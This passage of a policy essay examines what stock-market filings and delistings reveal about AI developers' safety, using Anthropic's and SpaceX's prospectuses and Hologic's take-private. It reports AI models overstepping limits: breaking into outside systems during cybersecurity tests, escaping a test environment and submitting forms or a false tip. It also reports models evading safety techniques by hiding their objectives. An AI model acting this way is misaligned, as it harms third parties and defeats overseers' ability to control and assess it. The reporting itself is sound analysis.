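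Supporters of disclosure can reply that securities law could work differently. Companies generally have to disclose a pollution case brought by a government body if they expect penalties of $300,000 or more. They may choose a higher threshold of up to $1 million, so even the largest companies must report fairly small cases. A similar rule for deaths and serious injuries would cover the triage accident. The SEC's 2026 proposals would instead reduce disclosure.

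Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about harm to people outside the company. In it, Anthropic would have to explain who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. He bases the proposal on Anthropic's duty as a public benefit corporation to report on its public purpose, and says that its reports so far describe effort more than results. The proposal would be hard to extend to Alphabet or Microsoft, which are ordinary corporations without that duty.

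### Reporting duties based on the activity or the developer

Many safety rules apply regardless of who owns the company. A maker of mammography machines answers to the FDA both before and after it goes private, because the duty comes from selling a medical device. It is harder to say what should trigger a similar duty for frontier AI, because one model can write software, advise patients and run a company's customer service.

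*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested from a group of academics in 2024, recommends that developers publish information about where they get their training data, how they manage risks, protect model weights and test models before release, and how people then use the models. The 10-K, the annual report that US public companies file, has no item on any of these except security, which it covers only in general terms.

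Bommasani and colleagues draw on an index that scored 14 developers in 2024 on how much they told the public. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for what developers did to reduce them and 15% for the effects of their models after release. The group included Google and Meta, which had filed 10-Ks for years, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, which were then private. The averages do not show whether the listed companies did better, but listing had not made this information standard across the industry.

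The history of tobacco supports the same conclusion. Bommasani and colleagues describe how cigarette companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research while paying for campaigns to cast doubt on those dangers. They add that they are not accusing AI companies of the same motives. Their paper does not discuss the stock market, but most of the big American cigarette makers were listed at the time, and decades of annual reports to the SEC did not make the companies' research public.

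They also want a system for reporting harms after release, and legal protection for outside researchers and whistleblowers. Existing whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal conduct, and an AI company could ignore its own safety policy without breaking the law. They would often make information public, because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens tend to notice harms first, but some of it would go only to a government agency or an approved auditor. They accept that publishing information does not fix anything by itself, and they mention the charge of "transparency washing", where disclosure takes the place of real change.

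Dean Ball, who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, examine who should have to report. They reject SB 1047's approach, in which the main trigger was the amount of computing used to train a model. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan also reject rules based on how people use AI. They argue that under a Texas bill of 2025, a small business might have needed a risk plan and an impact assessment just to advertise a job on social media.

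They would regulate the company instead. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research into general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Postponing its IPO would not exempt OpenAI from such a rule, and a private-equity fund that bought a frontier developer could not end the developer's obligations by filing Form 15. The rule could also cover dangers that have little to do with any particular model. Their examples include a spy stealing a powerful algorithm, an employee sabotaging safety systems, and a company quietly abolishing an internal safeguard.

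One version of Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would resemble the SEC's system of 10-Ks and 8-Ks. Developers would report regularly on the new capabilities and dangerous tendencies they had found, and on the tests they had used. They would file an extra report when they made a major decision that could cause severe harm. Unlike in SEC filings, they would have to consider danger to anyone, regardless of its effect on the share price. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open whether these reports should go to the public or only to the government.

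| Trigger for the duty | Example | Effect of a take-private | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed or widely held shares | 10-K | Duty usually ends | Leaves out harm that is not material to investors |
| Use of AI in certain decisions | Texas bill, 2025 | None | Covers many trivial uses |
| Computing used to train a model | California's SB 1047 | None | Misses small but capable models |
| Developer's research spending | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text | None if spending stays above the threshold | Misses dangerous models from smaller companies |

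Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a company could not easily escape their proposal by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, because banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one, and there are so few frontier developers that evasion would be obvious. They have no good answer if dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller companies. Their proposal also leaves out narrow systems, such as software that classifies images, so it would not cover Hologic's scan-reading tools, whose oversight would still depend on the FDA.

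By August 2026, three states had passed laws on frontier developers' safety frameworks, according to ARI (2026), an advocacy group. Lawfare reports that the White House is considering an industry body whose rules would bind every frontier developer. Such rules could complement securities law, since safety rules written for dangerous models may not require a developer to publish its debts or computing contracts.

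### Private ownership and caution

Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, worries about how a stock-market listing affects a company's decisions. He said on the podcast *Hard Fork* that Anthropic became a public benefit corporation partly to reduce shareholders' influence on safety, but that limiting their influence gets "much harder" once index funds and pensioners own the shares. Futurism quoted his remarks before Anthropic's IPO.

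The argument depends on how managers respond to a share price. Suppose a developer finds a fault in a new model and could delay the release by three months to fix it. If the company is private, the chief executive has to persuade a few large investors, who cannot easily sell, to accept the delay. If it is listed, thousands of investors can sell within minutes of the announcement, which would lower the value of the shares that managers and staff own. Managers who expect this may release the model on time with the fault.

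Research on listed companies gives the argument some support. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives, mostly at listed companies, for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). About 80% said they would cut spending on things like research and maintenance to meet an earnings target. The survey didn't cover safety testing, but managers can also cut spending on that without immediately affecting sales.

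OpenAI's comments on its own IPO also fit the argument, though they are vague. In June, the company said that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" and called the timing "a complicated set of tradeoffs", according to Morningstar's *OpenAI joins the mega-AI lab IPO race, but timing is uncertain*. OpenAI did not mention safety or say what the plans were. In September, Altman first gave safety work as the reason for waiting.

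But private investors also want their money back. Roose said that slowing down was "already going to be hard" because AI companies had raised enormous sums. In July 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were both still private, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes every company as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Two months before Anthropic listed, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described a race for market share and investors' cash. Karpf was criticising *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which Anthropic's chief executive had also warned that commercial incentives could cause a "race to the bottom".

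A listing can increase legal pressure on directors to consider a public purpose as well as profit. Directors of a Delaware company owe shareholders the same basic duties before and after an IPO. In a public benefit corporation, listing makes it easier for shareholders to sue if directors fail to weigh the public purpose. Shareholders need 2% of the shares to sue in a private company, but $2 million worth is enough in a listed one. A 2% stake in Anthropic would cost more than $20 billion.

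### Anthropic's delay after its IPO

Anthropic soon provided a case that counts against Roose's argument. On 30 November 2026, 11 days after the listing, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed the start of pretraining (the first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He gave his reasons in an essay on his website, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident prompted the decision, and that the delay would last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was also moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security work.

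Anthropic's shares rose after the delay, which is evidence against the claim that shareholders punish delay. The South Korean news site iNews24 reported that the shares opened roughly 7% higher and closed up 15.9% at $106.45, their highest closing price since the IPO, adding about $190 billion to the company's value (정, 2026, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*). It also reported that some in the market thought the safety measures had increased trust in the company.

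It also gives other possible reasons for the rise. The shares had fallen below their IPO price the week before, so some buyers were probably looking for a bargain. Technology shares in general were rising. Reuters had also reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, which investors may have taken as a sign of the company's technical lead.

To isolate the effect of one announcement, researchers normally measure how a share moves with the market over several months and subtract the expected movement, but Anthropic's shares had traded for only six days. Subtracting the Nasdaq index's 1.45% rise leaves about 14 percentage points of the gain, while subtracting Alphabet's 7.4% rise leaves about 8. The shares had also fallen by about 10% during their second day of trading and risen on the Friday before the announcement, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic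 Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) notes. Investors did not panic, but we can't tell from the price whether they liked the delay.

The delay may also have been too small to test shareholders' patience much. Amodei considers six weeks substantial, since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), replying for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called the essay a step in the right direction but said that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland wanted a pause in AI research as soon as possible. Anthropic could also keep selling its existing models during the delay. Withdrawing a profitable model for six months would test shareholders' patience much better.

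No one can know whether Anthropic would have waited longer as a private company. It had already made temporary changes to its pace by early September, before it listed, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI paused its training while private, after AI had broken into other companies' systems to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes. So AI companies have slowed down under both kinds of ownership. In these few cases, a frightening incident and the chief executive's views seem to have mattered at least as much as shareholders.

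The argument for private caution is also hard to prove, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a private company that delays a model is spending the time on safety or running late. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing", and that companies should use the extra time to build serious controls. A private company could meet that demand by letting inspectors in or publishing its results. The argument for private caution is an argument against having a share price, so it doesn't justify keeping a private company's accounts and accidents secret. HCA reported to the SEC for years without listed shares, and a size-based rule like Reed's could require the same of OpenAI.

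### The disputed questions

Much of the disagreement is about five factual questions, and the answers may differ between a frontier AI developer and a maker of medical scanners.

- What do filings contain? Lee and Reed's case extends to safety only if filings contain safety information that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. If AI companies mostly publish general warnings, Chakravorti is right and a take-private costs the public little safety information.
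- What vanishes on delisting? A company's 10-Ks stop, but court records, bondholders' reports and regulators' databases may still contain some of the same facts. The loss is greatest for information that only the 10-K had, which is more likely to be about debts and suppliers than about faults in a model.
- Does shareholders' attention change conduct? Investors might press a company to fix a danger that could cost them money, or they might press it to release a model early, as Roose fears. It is also possible that they mostly ignore safety until an accident moves the share price.
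- Do private owners run safer operations? If private ownership allows caution, accidents should become rarer, or safety spending should rise, after a take-private. A private-equity fund that has borrowed heavily may have the opposite incentive, because it needs cash to repay the debt.
- Do regulators publish a substitute? A confidential report can help a regulator make a system safer, but it does not help a hospital choose between two suppliers. Bommasani and colleagues' approach could replace filings for the public only where the reports are public, and it would still need to cover the company's finances.

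## What AI companies' stock-market filings say about safety

SpaceX published its prospectus on 20 May 2026 and Anthropic followed on 26 October, so the public can now see what two frontier developers disclose when securities law requires it. Most of what they disclosed about accidents and model faults was already public. The new facts were mainly financial, such as gaps in insurance, commitments to buy computing power, and reserves for lawsuits. A study of annual reports (10-Ks) from thousands of other listed companies found much less detail.

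Companies face more pressure to disclose fully in a prospectus than in almost any other filing. Buyers of the shares can sue over a material omission without proving intent, SEC staff comment on the drafts, and many journalists and analysts read the final version. A routine annual report (10-K) gets less attention.

Some passages in a prospectus disclose facts that were not previously public. Others repeat what the company, a regulator or the press had already published. The rest are generic warnings that almost any AI developer could have written.

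### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's IPO filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). At 69,800 words, the section is more than four times as long as the one Meta wrote for its IPO (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, went through the filing and found much of it technical, routine or repeated many times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

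The most unusual warnings are about Anthropic's use of its own models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, quotes a passage in which Anthropic says its models write a large and growing share of its code and do a growing amount of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend, could spoil that research, open security holes in Anthropic's systems or corrupt the training of later models. Anthropic added that its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, for instance by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result".

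An outsider would want to know about these specific weaknesses, but Anthropic had already written about them at greater length. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has about 60 pages on misalignment, including an appendix on how the company monitors its models when its own staff use them. The report lists several limitations, including that models may have more hidden abilities than Anthropic believes and may notice more often than it believes that someone is testing them. Anthropic publishes such a report every three to six months, and a separate document with each new model.

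A safety researcher would therefore have learned little about misalignment from the S-1, but a pension fund manager who had never opened the Risk Report might have learned a lot. Anthropic is also more strictly liable for errors in the S-1 than in a risk report.

Mowshowitz thinks the legal form made Anthropic less frank. On his reading, the S-1 mentions the danger to humanity only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem, so that Anthropic looks like a normal company. The sentence he seems to have in mind begins "Concerns have been raised" and warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It attributes the worry to people inside and outside the company but doesn't give management's view. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been much blunter elsewhere. According to Nolan, he has put the chance that AI destroys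 humanity at between 10% and 25%.

ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its most capable models have shown abilities that could "provide meaningful assistance to malicious actors" who want chemical or biological weapons. According to Ortutay, Anthropic had already disclosed in September that it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons.

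### The incidents in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic told investors about four cases in which its models got into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In one, Mills reports, a model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, changed some settings and reached a person's private information. Anthropic said it had found no sign that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight.

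Anthropic had already published all four cases. It described three on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It published the fourth on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

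The September post also explains how Anthropic missed one of the four tests. Its first search, of about 141,000 test transcripts, overlooked a set in which the model also had internet access. Staff noticed that set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. All four tests came from the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but someone had set it up wrongly.

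On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added some milder cases. In some, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic did not name the organisations, which included US government agencies, partly at their request. Philadelphia police said an Anthropic model submitted a false tip about a homicide in July, ABC News reports. This may be one of the same cases. If so, the people affected disclosed details that the company had withheld.

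Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed serious incidents on their own websites in July, while they were still private, which suggests that the public does not depend on securities filings to learn about AI accidents. But both companies had given the SEC confidential draft prospectuses in June, so they knew they might soon have to describe such incidents under threat of lawsuits. It is hard to tell what a company with no plans to go public would have disclosed.

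The prospectus did contain at least one legal matter that was probably new to most readers. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic disclosed an investigative demand from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. The FTC normally keeps its investigations confidential, and Anthropic disclosed this one earlier than the SEC's rule on legal proceedings usually requires.

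### Insurance, computing and control at Anthropic

Insurance would normally pay much of the compensation if an AI accident hurt many people. Anthropic warned that a catastrophe might be too large for any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", to cover. The general problem was well known. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits because insurers would not fully cover AI risks. Since then, state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

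Anthropic also disclosed in the S-1 that its insurance had not covered all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement and that it had promised to cover some other parties' losses without limit, as Sellers reports. Mowshowitz puts the company's money on hand at about $131 billion. That could pay for a large accident, but probably not for a catastrophe of the kind Anthropic warns about.

The prospectus was most useful for judging whether Anthropic can afford to keep its models running. Mills puts its computing commitments at $750 billion, and Mowshowitz at roughly $800 billion, or about six times the money it has. Some contracts require minimum payments even if customers use less than expected. Missing an obligation under one agreement could put Anthropic in default on others and endanger its access to computing. Anthropic also admitted that it had underestimated its needs in the past, and it depends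 on a few big customers, including SpaceX and Microsoft. A hospital that relies on Claude for record-keeping could see from this how the service might fail even if nothing is wrong with the model.

The accounts also show that Anthropic's loss of about $80 billion is a misleading measure of its finances. Mowshowitz explains that the loss arose because Anthropic's rising share value increased the accounting value of notes it had issued to investors. Its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive, at $3.9 billion.

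Some of Anthropic's large contracts had been reported while the company was private. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investor newsletter from June, listed a reported commitment of more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud business, a chip lease of about $36 billion, and a contract to pay xAI $1.25 billion a month ($15 billion a year) for computing. SpaceX's prospectus disclosed the xAI contract five months before Anthropic published its own prospectus. A private AI operator's biggest contracts can therefore become public through the other party's filings, if that party has to file public reports and the contract is material to it.

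On control over safety decisions, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that a trust with no financial stake in the company can elect most of the directors, while a special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on other matters. The share was created for the IPO, whereas the trust had been public knowledge for years.

### SpaceX's prospectus and the Grok chatbot

SpaceX had to describe xAI's chatbot Grok in its filing when the product was already in trouble with the authorities. Grok has a "Spicy" mode, in which users can make explicit images and videos, and an "Unhinged" voice mode with a combative personality. Gizmodo reported that SpaceX told investors these features could produce misinformation and sexual or exploitative images of people who had not consented. SpaceX warned that they could also lead to lawsuits, regulatory action and a loss of users or advertisers.

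SpaceX said in a statement reported by PC Gamer that allegations that people had used Grok to make sexualised images of minors were under investigation in the United States and abroad. This was already well known by May, because regulators in several countries had announced their inquiries months earlier and reporters had covered them widely.

Reuters obtained SpaceX's filing in April, when it was still confidential, and reported that the company listed the "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past" among the possible consequences of inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery (The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026)). SpaceX did not name the markets in that sentence, but newspapers had reported that Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January.

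The most informative item was SpaceX's reserve for litigation losses. *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* (Zeff and Dave, 2026) reports that the company had set aside $530 million as of December 2025, partly because of complaints about sexualised Grok images. This figure also covers other disputes, so it is only an upper limit on what SpaceX had set aside for Grok.

A reserve is better evidence than a risk factor because companies can't record one just as a precaution. Under US accounting rules, a company records a loss from a lawsuit when the loss is probable and it can estimate the amount. So SpaceX must have thought it would probably have to pay, and its auditors had to examine that judgement. The amount was only 0.03% of the $1.75 trillion valuation SpaceX was seeking. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, used the prospectus as evidence when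 it classified the matter as an AI incident in its public database (OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026)).

Some investors thought SpaceX had left out too much about xAI. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, wrote a letter about the omissions, Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports. One point in the letter was about testing xAI's assets for impairment, an unexpected fall in the value that a company can recover from an asset. An impairment test could show that SpaceX had overpaid for xAI or that the business was doing badly.

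A company's accounts bear indirectly on safety, because a struggling AI business may have less to spend on testing and monitoring. SpaceX's warning about combining businesses is too general to show whether this is happening. It described the work as "inherently complex, costly and time-consuming" and mentioned continuing changes in personnel and organisation. If half of xAI's safety staff had resigned, that wording would have covered the resignations, but readers would not have learned of them.

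SOC was also waiting for the SEC's comments on the prospectus. SEC staff publish their letters to a company, and its replies, some weeks after a review ends. This correspondence sometimes shows which questions the company at first avoided. There is no such correspondence for a private company that never files for an offering.

### Which passages were new

| Kind of information | Passage | Company | New to the public? |
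|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents and investigations | Four intrusions during cybersecurity tests | Anthropic | No, the company had published them in July and September |
| | FTC investigative demand | Anthropic | Probably |
| | Inquiries into sexualised Grok images, lost markets | SpaceX | No, regulators and the press had reported them |
| | $530 million reserve for lawsuits | SpaceX | Yes |
| Known weaknesses | Models doing safety research, alignment harder to measure | Anthropic | No, the August Risk Report covers these subjects |
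| | Danger to humanity from advanced AI | Anthropic | Generic warning |
| | Harmful content from Grok's looser modes | SpaceX | Generic warning about well-known features |
| Safety spending and staff | Belief that AI companies "must invest in safety and alignment" | Anthropic | Generic statement |
| | Continuing changes in AI personnel | SpaceX | Generic warning |
| Control over safety decisions | Trust that can elect most directors | Anthropic | No |
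| | Founders' special share | Anthropic | Probably |
| Finances and suppliers | Total computing commitments and the risk of linked defaults | Anthropic | Mostly, though the press had reported some contracts |
| | Limits of its own insurance, unlimited promises to cover losses | Anthropic | Mostly |
| | Anthropic's $1.25 billion-a-month computing contract | SpaceX | Yes |

If Anthropic went private again and kept publishing its risk reports, the public would still know a good deal about its models but much less about its debts, contracts and legal exposure. But those reports are partly a matter of company policy, and securities law would not stop Anthropic from cutting them back. The prospectus also contained little useful information about safety spending and staff. Someone comparing the two companies would want to know how many people each employs to test models for dangerous abilities,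 and whether that number is rising.

### AI risks in other companies' annual reports

Anthropic is an unusual company to judge filings by, because it markets itself partly on its concern about risk. A broader study, *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025), examined more than 30,000 annual reports (10-Ks) from over 7,000 companies, covering 2020 to 2024.

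A software search of each report's standard sections for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "chatbot" found over 110,000 matches in about 50,700 sentences. The share of companies that named AI in their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024, with most of the increase in the last two years. But the average company had only 2.7 sentences on AI risk in 2024. About a quarter of all companies named AI as a risk without mentioning it in the description of their business, so many of them were probably thinking of competitors, hackers or new laws.

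The researchers checked 385 randomly selected matches by hand and found only two that had nothing to do with AI. The search therefore rarely picked up irrelevant text, but this check did not measure how many relevant passages it missed. The search terms include none specific to driverless vehicles, so a carmaker's warning about "autonomous driving" would count only if the sentence also contained a term such as "AI".

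To find out what the warnings were about, the team read a sample from 50 companies: the ten largest US technology companies, 20 companies chosen at random, and another 20 that had first named AI as a risk in 2024 without describing it as part of their business. After removing headings and empty phrases, they had 444 sentences. Two researchers independently labelled each sentence as one or more of legal, competitive, reputational or societal. They agreed on 82% to 95.5% of the sentences, depending on the category, and settled the rest by discussion.

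On average, companies wrote 11 sentences about legal risks, such as new regulations, and eight about competition. They wrote five about harm to society, a category that includes misuse, privacy breaches, bias and system failures. None of the sentences discussed dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help make weapons.

That gap is striking because the sample included Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which all develop advanced AI models. Google published a framework for handling dangerous capabilities in May 2024, months before Alphabet filed the 10-K in question. A reader would have learned more from the company's website than from its filing, as with Anthropic's incidents.

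Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that the largest technology companies tended to blame societal risks on others, such as users who might misuse their models, and seldom acknowledged that their own design decisions could cause harm. Much of the language was also too general to be useful. Meta, for example, wrote that there could be "no assurance that the usage of AI will enhance our products", a warning that would apply to almost any investment.

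A few companies were more specific. Cognizant, which provides computer services, warned that testing AI for security, accuracy and bias was costly and could reduce its profits. An outsider could at least follow up by asking how much the company spends on testing.

The evidence that many warnings are generic is weaker than the evidence for the percentages, because the researchers did not measure how generic each sentence was and 50 companies are a small sample. Most companies in the wider study only use AI, and the results do not separate those that run critical systems. The data end with reports for 2024, before AI agents started breaking into other companies' systems. Filings for 2026 may well be more specific, if only because there are now more incidents to describe.

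The team wants the SEC to write more detailed rules on AI risks, as it did for cybersecurity in 2023. However, earlier research found that companies wrote more about cybersecurity after the SEC issued guidance on it, and researchers still disagree about whether the additional text was any better.

### Why lawyers prefer long, vague warnings

Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Research, praised US markets in Ortutay's article because companies must outline their risks "in a very clear way". But the law gives companies good reasons to be long-winded. A warning takes almost no effort to add, and a company that omits one could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in court, so a lawyer who is unsure whether to include a risk will usually include it.

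Warnings also protect a company from lawsuits when its forecasts prove wrong. Under a 1995 law, shareholders generally can't sue a reporting company over a forecast accompanied by "meaningful cautionary statements". The law does not cover IPOs, but courts apply a similar principle to them. The Jerusalem Post mentioned this protection when it reported on SpaceX's warnings, and added that a company does not necessarily expect the events it warns about.

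Specific disclosures also carry legal and commercial risks. If the developer of the hypothetical triage tool that underrates the signs of sepsis disclosed in a 10-K that the tool missed 4% of cases in patients over 80, hospitals would find the figure very useful. But if patients died, their families' lawyers would cite it in court, competitors would use it in sales presentations, and investors could sue if the real figure was 6%. Writing "Our products may contain errors" avoids these problems, but hospitals learn nothing from it because the makers of good and bad tools can both write it.

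The SEC has tried to make the warnings more useful. Since 2020, it has required companies with more than 15 pages of risk factors to add a summary of no more than two pages, and to put risks that could apply to any company under a separate heading at the end. Even so, Anthropic's risk factors section is six times as long as the 15-page threshold.

Some evidence suggests that risk factors are still worth reading for changes from one report to the next. *Lazy Prices* (Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen, 2020) compared successive reports from the same companies. Companies that substantially changed their wording went on to do worse on the stock market than companies that mostly repeated last year's text, and changes to the risk factors were especially informative. The study was about share prices, but the same method could help someone looking for safety problems. If a maker of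 diagnostic software adds a sentence about errors in its image analysis, a reader can ask what happened that year. Anthropic and SpaceX do not yet have earlier 10-Ks to compare, and a company that is taken private stops publishing new ones.

### Warnings about things that have already happened

A warning can be literally true and still mislead. If a company writes that hackers "could" steal its customers' data, most readers will assume that the company knows of no such theft. If hackers stole the data last month, the warning is still accurate about the future, but those readers now believe something false.

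The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has taken action against companies whose filings described a risk as hypothetical when they knew it had already happened. By the end of 2015, Facebook knew that a researcher had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, but for more than two years its filings said only that such misuse might happen. Facebook paid the SEC $100 million in 2019 to settle the case. In 2024 the computer services company Unisys paid $4 million in a similar case. It had described cyber risks as hypothetical although it knew that hackers had broken in twice and taken gigabytes of data.

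Courts disagree about when shareholders can sue over such warnings. In 2023 the federal appeals court for the western states let a lawsuit against Facebook proceed, holding that the warnings could be misleading even if Facebook did not yet know how much the misuse would harm its business. In a 2015 case against the restaurant company Yum! Brands, the appeals court in Cincinnati had taken nearly the opposite view, that a warning about the future is not a statement about the present. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question. Anthropic has its headquarters in San Francisco, where the stricter Facebook ruling applies.

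Lawyers have adopted standard wording to acknowledge that a risk has already occurred. Anthropic wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", and SpaceX added that it had lost access to markets "in the past". This is an improvement because readers learn that these events happened, but they still don't learn when, how often, or how bad they were. They can find much of that information on Anthropic's website and can look for SpaceX's in old newspapers. If an AI operator publishes nothing else and has avoided the press, a few words like these might be all the public gets.

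Anthropic did not use the formula when it warned about its ability to measure alignment, saying only that this ability "may decline". If it had already declined by October, the warning would have the same defect as Facebook's. Outsiders cannot tell from the prospectus whether it had, and an investor would struggle to prove it either way. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic intends to have outside evaluators work inside the company. They could find out much more easily, but the public would benefit only if they were free to publish the answer.

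## What disappears when an AI operator is delisted

Anthropic and SpaceX have only just started filing, but three companies that left the stock market show what happens when the reports stop. The private-equity firms Blackstone and TPG bought Hologic, which makes breast scanners and scan-reading software, in April 2026. Twitter went private in 2022, and its business reappeared in SpaceX's prospectus almost four years later. TuSimple, which developed driverless trucks, delisted from Nasdaq in 2024 while it still had outside shareholders.

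In each case, the company stopped publishing some information because the law no longer required it, and some because the people in charge decided to stop. A private company may still post its accounts online, so both kinds of loss involved a choice. A more useful way to separate them is to ask whether the company could have stopped publishing the same information while it was listed.

A listed company must file an annual report (Form 10-K), so delisting is the cause when its annual accounts end. But a company can drop a voluntary report or end researchers' access to its data while it is still listed. Meta was a listed company in 2024 when it ended such access by closing CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics used to track what spread on Facebook.

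### How Hologic stopped reporting

Hologic was an early seller of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. In 2006 it bought a company that specialized in this software, and Hologic's current product is called Genius AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Private equity firms set to acquire Hologic in $18B deal*. Hologic also makes the scanners, and about 17,000 of its 3D machines are installed worldwide, according to its *Sustainability Report FY 2025*.

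Hologic became less open well before it was delisted. When it announced its sale on 21 October 2025, it said it would give no forecast for the coming year and hold no earnings calls while the deal was pending. Analysts use these calls to question executives in public, but no law requires companies to hold them. Hologic therefore took no such questions for more than five months while it was still listed and under its old board.

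Hologic kept filing its compulsory reports. Intrinsic Alpha's *Hologic, Inc*, a list of the company's filings, shows the last 10-K on 18 November 2025 and the last 10-Q on 29 January 2026, with several 8-Ks around those dates. Hologic also amended the 10-K on 22 January. The amendment probably added details of directors and pay that companies usually put in the proxy statement, since the deadline for adding them was three days later.

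The final report on the list is Hologic's *Form 8-K* (2026), filed on 7 April, the day the sale closed. In it, Hologic said it had asked Nasdaq to suspend trading before the market opened and to file Form 25, which delists the shares. Hologic would then file Form 15 to end its reporting duties.

Hologic was also paying off two sets of bonds, $400 million due in 2028 and $950 million due in 2029, and had already given the money to the bondholders' trustee. Unlike HCA after its buyout, Hologic therefore has no apparent reason to file anything more with the SEC. Its investor page now has phone numbers for former shareholders and a short notice that Hologic is a private company.

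Hologic's second financial quarter ended in late March, about ten days before the sale closed. The 10-Q for that quarter would have been due in early May, so the public missed one more set of results.

Outsiders may still learn indirectly about revenue from Hologic's breast-health business. According to the press release on the completed sale (Hologic, 2026), former shareholders can receive up to $1.50 a share for each of two financial years if the business meets revenue goals. With about 223 million shares, that is up to $335 million a year, so a payment would be hard to keep secret. Outsiders could infer from it that sales were good, but not whether the software was good.

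### Hologic's 10-K, item by item

Much of a 10-K's wording carries over from year to year, so Hologic's fiscal 2024 10-K and its final 10-Q show roughly what readers of its annual report have lost.

Hologic's warnings about the risks of AI in its products were never informative. In its risk factors for fiscal 2024, reproduced in Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*, Hologic warned that AI in healthcare carried clinical risks from "potential misdiagnosis or misinformation" and could weaken doctors' judgement. The passage names no product and gives no error rate. Hologic added that there could be no assurance that such technologies "will enhance our products", which is almost exactly what Meta wrote in its 10-K. A radiologist who wanted to know how many cancers Genius AI misses had to look at medical studies and FDA documents, and can still do so.

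The FDA publishes recalls and warning letters whoever owns the company, so this information stays public after a delisting. The FDA also gives more detail than Hologic did. Hologic wrote that FDA inspections "have in the past included" warning letters and lists of faults found at its factories, without saying when, at which factory or about which product.

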